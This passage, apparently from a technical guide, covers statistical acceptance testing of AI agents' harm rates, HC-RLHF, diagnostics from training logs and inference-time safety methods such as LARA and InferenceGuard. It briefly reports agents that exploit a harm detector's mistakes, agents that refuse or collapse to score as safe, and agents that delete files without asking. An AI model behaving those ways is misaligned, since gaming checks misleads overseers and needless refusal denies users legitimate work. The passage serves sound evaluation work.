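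No detector catches every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If a detector catches half of violations, the upper bound on the true violation rate is twice the upper bound on the detected rate.

An agent that declines every request passes any harm limit, so the tester should report task completion and refusals alongside the violation rate. Asking a question is different from refusing. *RUBAS* tested agents with the request to "clear unnecessary files", and most of the comparison agents deleted files without asking, while the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation. The test needs a simulated user who can answer such questions, or runs in which the agent stops to ask will count as failures.

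### How many runs a limit needs

Suppose the agent finishes n independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 300 clean runs the bound is just under 1%. A limit of 0.1% needs about ten times as many, and every violation adds to the number:

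| Violations seen | Runs needed for a 1% limit | Runs needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also arrives at 299 prompts for a 1% harm rate in chat models. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, which is enough for that test but far too few to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Getting no harmful responses to all 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%.

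An agent's true violation rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it completes 299 runs without a violation only 22% of the time. If the tester instead plans 1,950 runs and allows up to 12 violations, this agent passes about 81% of the time, and the confidence is still 95%. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a simulated robot. About 45 clean episodes were enough to certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence, but the number of episodes needed grew rapidly as the observed failure rate approached the limit.

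Testing mainly on hazardous jobs takes fewer runs. Suppose hazards occur in 10% of normal jobs and the agent does harm only when one is present. A 0.1% limit on harm across all jobs is then a 1% limit on hazardous jobs, so 299 hazardous runs without harm can replace 2,995 ordinary ones. The tester has to know how common the hazards are, and the hazards planted in the tests have to resemble real ones.

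Kaur makes a related point about attacks on a model. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails.

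All these figures assume independent runs. Ten runs on each of 30 requests may give much less information than one run on each of 300 requests. If each request either always goes wrong or never does, the 300 repeated runs count as only 30, and the bound if none goes wrong is 9.5%.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. The paper also points out that a 0% reported without the number of runs might not mean zero events, since the developer may have rounded it.

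Trying several checkpoints and keeping one that passes also weakens the test. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% passes the 299-run test about 5% of the time. If the trainer tests ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The trainer should use other data to choose the checkpoint and use the acceptance set only once.

A small rate per run grows quickly over repeated use. This table gives the chance of at least one violation, again assuming independent runs:

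| Violation rate per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

On CAPE-Bench, Dong and colleagues report a 38% chance that the untrained Qwen agent causes harm in at least one of 16 runs of the same request, although its harm rate works out at about 3% per run. A limit for an agent used every day should therefore start from the acceptable risk over a month or a year. For a 1% risk over 1,000 jobs, the limit per job is 0.001%, which would take about 300,000 runs without harm to verify. Few trainers can run that many long agent tasks, so part of the protection has to come from backups and confirmation steps.

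### HC-RLHF: a safety test as part of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes an acceptance test part of the training algorithm. The method, HC-RLHF, is a variant of Safe RLHF with three steps:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. It trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic limit. Instead of keeping the average cost below a threshold τ, it keeps the average plus K standard deviations below τ. K is larger when the batches or the safety-test set are smaller. The researchers also scale K up because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, and some of them will look safe by luck.
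3. It runs the candidate on the safety-test prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is at or below τ, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the original model.

With m test prompts, the bound is

average cost + t · s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t distribution. Suppose τ = 0, the average cost is −0.5, s is 10, and the confidence level is 90%. With 4,000 prompts the bound is about −0.3, so the model passes. With 100 prompts it is about +0.8, and the algorithm returns no model.

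The paper proves that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, which was 10% in the experiments. HC-RLHF can return such a model only if its computed upper bound is below the model's true cost, and a valid 90% bound is that low at most 10% of the time.

This guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular accepted model. If 90 of 100 candidates are over the limit, up to nine of them may pass on average. If nine do, nearly half of the accepted models are over the limit, even if all ten candidates within the limit also pass.

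The proof assumes that the test samples are independent and that their average is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. It also assumes that the cost model is correct. That is a bigger assumption here than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses, without the extra terms that fix the zero point. The limit still applies to an average, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones.

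The researchers ran the method 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, and it never returned a model over the limit. By the calculation above, 30 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 9.5% at 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked, not that the test can reject a model that exceeds the limit.

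A second experiment with Llama-3.2-3B used thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Safe RLHF might have met those too if it had been trained against a slightly stricter limit than the one in the test. GPT-4 also compared the harmlessness of the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF higher on 46 and Safe RLHF higher on 29, and the rest were tied.

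These tests covered chat models. To use the method with a yes/no harm cost for an agent, a trainer would have to replace the t-test. When a sample contains no violations, its average and standard deviation are both zero, so even with only 20 runs the t-test's upper bound on the violation rate is zero, while the exact bound is 14%. The paper suggests Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution, but that would require about 15,000 clean runs to support a 1% limit, compared with 299 for the exact calculation.

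The guarantee also assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. For an agent, the tools and everything they act on must match too. Suppose an agent does harm in 5% of hazardous jobs and in no others. If 10% of jobs are hazardous, its overall rate is 0.5%, and it can pass a 1% limit. In an office where 40% of jobs are hazardous, the same agent has a rate of 2%. A new tool can also raise the rate, for example if the old delete command moved files to a trash folder and the new one erases them. The confidence bound from the old test doesn't cover either case, so the tester has to run a new test.

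### Reading the training record

If the agent fails, the logs from training often point to the reason.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier keeps rising | False alarms above the limit, a limit the agent can't reach, or two limits that conflict | Read the flagged runs by hand, then train with one limit removed |
| The multiplier and the harm rate swing up and down | The policy responds late, or the multiplier's steps are too large | Reduce the step size and see whether the swings narrow |
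| The multiplier rises but harm doesn't fall | Normalization cancels the penalty, or the agent has stopped trying the careful route | Recompute the careful rollouts' advantages with a higher multiplier |
| Cost is near zero and few tasks get done | The penalty is so high that refusing pays, or the detector flags harmless calls | Count refusals on requests without a hazard |
| Cost falls on the training detector only | The agent exploits the detector's mistakes | Score several checkpoints with a second detector |
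| Runs stop containing valid tool calls | The policy has collapsed | Run a tool-calling benchmark unrelated to safety |

The last symptom is easy to miss because an agent that can't call tools does very little harm with them. *RUBAS* checked for it with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right functions. It flagged a run if the score fell below 0.5% and most outputs repeated text or contained no tool call. It then repeated the training with two more random seeds and reported the run as degenerate only if all three had collapsed.

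The table gives some of their results. Average risk combines four agent-safety benchmarks, and lower is better.

| Model | Average risk | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before safety training | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with DPO (degenerate) | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with RUBAS | 24.8% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before safety training | 37.1% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, trained with DPO (degenerate) | 6.9% | 0.0% |
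| GLM-4.7-Flash, trained with RUBAS | 28.2% | 71.0% |

A trainer who looked only at safety scores would choose the two broken models. But the 0.5% cut-off excludes only models that have collapsed completely. DPO lowered the smaller Qwen3-8B's BFCL score from 83.7% to 60.7%, a serious loss for an agent but still far above the cut-off. A trainer choosing a checkpoint would do better to set the cut-off a few points below the starting model's score.

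### Adjusting the trade-off without retraining

If a trained agent is slightly too harmful or too cautious, its trainer may not want to pay for another training run. Two methods can adjust the balance while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Either method changes the system's behaviour, so the tester has to repeat the acceptance test.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* starts with a finished chat model, a reward model r and a cost model c. Its method, LARA, searches for the multiplier λ at which the average cost just meets the limit. LARA samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts, reweights them by exp((r − λc)/β), as in the best-policy formula behind DPO, and computes their average cost. Raising λ never increases that average, so a binary search over the same responses finds the right value.

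One way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the software keeps the one with the highest r − λc. Here are three responses with invented rewards and costs:

| Response | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with a dangerous detail | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | −5.0 |
| Answer without that detail | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
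| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The software picks the dangerous answer at λ = 0, the edited one at 0.6 and the refusal at 2.

The paper's guarantee covers the average cost of whole responses, as in Safe RLHF, and assumes that the calibration prompts resemble the prompts used in deployment. If no finite multiplier meets the limit, the search stops at the top of its range and the guarantee doesn't apply. The paper calls the method a heuristic when a decoder uses the same λ to choose one token at a time. Best-of-N also only approximates the policy used in the calculation. With N = 1, for example, it returns the original model's response whatever the value of λ.

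The researchers tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with prompts from BeaverTails, a chat-safety dataset. With best-of-N, responses stayed within the cost limit at the calibrated λ but exceeded it at smaller values. LARA did better than the other inference-time methods, though Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, however, best-of-N's were about equally harmless with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. But GPT-4o-mini rated three token-by-token methods as more harmless as λ rose, so best-of-N may have been choosing responses that only the cost models score as safer.

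Applying best-of-N to complete agent runs would require carrying out N sets of tool calls and keeping the best, which is impossible on a user's real disk. The software would instead have to score each proposed call before running it, and the guarantee for whole responses would no longer apply.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) aims for a stricter limit that applies to the total cost of every response. Its method tracks the remaining safety budget and makes the task score infinitely bad once the budget runs out. Any policy that has a chance of exceeding the budget then has an infinitely bad expected score. So if some policy has a finite expected score, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. The argument requires that costs are never negative, so that harmless text can't refill the budget.

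The InferenceGuard software can only approximate the perfect solution that the theorem describes. It replaces infinity with a large number, samples several continuations of the text at a time and keeps the best ones. A small network can use the language model's internal state to predict whether a continuation will stay within budget. The search fails if the network is wrong or if none of the sampled continuations is safe.

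With Alpaca-7B as the base model, 91.04% of responses to chat prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset stayed within the budget. The figure was 100% with Beaver-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made much safer. The same cost model defined the budget and scored the results, so a second detector might have found more violations.

This method suits text generation, where the software can compute the cost of a continuation before anyone sees it, better than tool calls, whose cost isn't known until they run. The theorem also requires a policy that never exceeds the budget, which the disk-space agent could guarantee only by declining every request.
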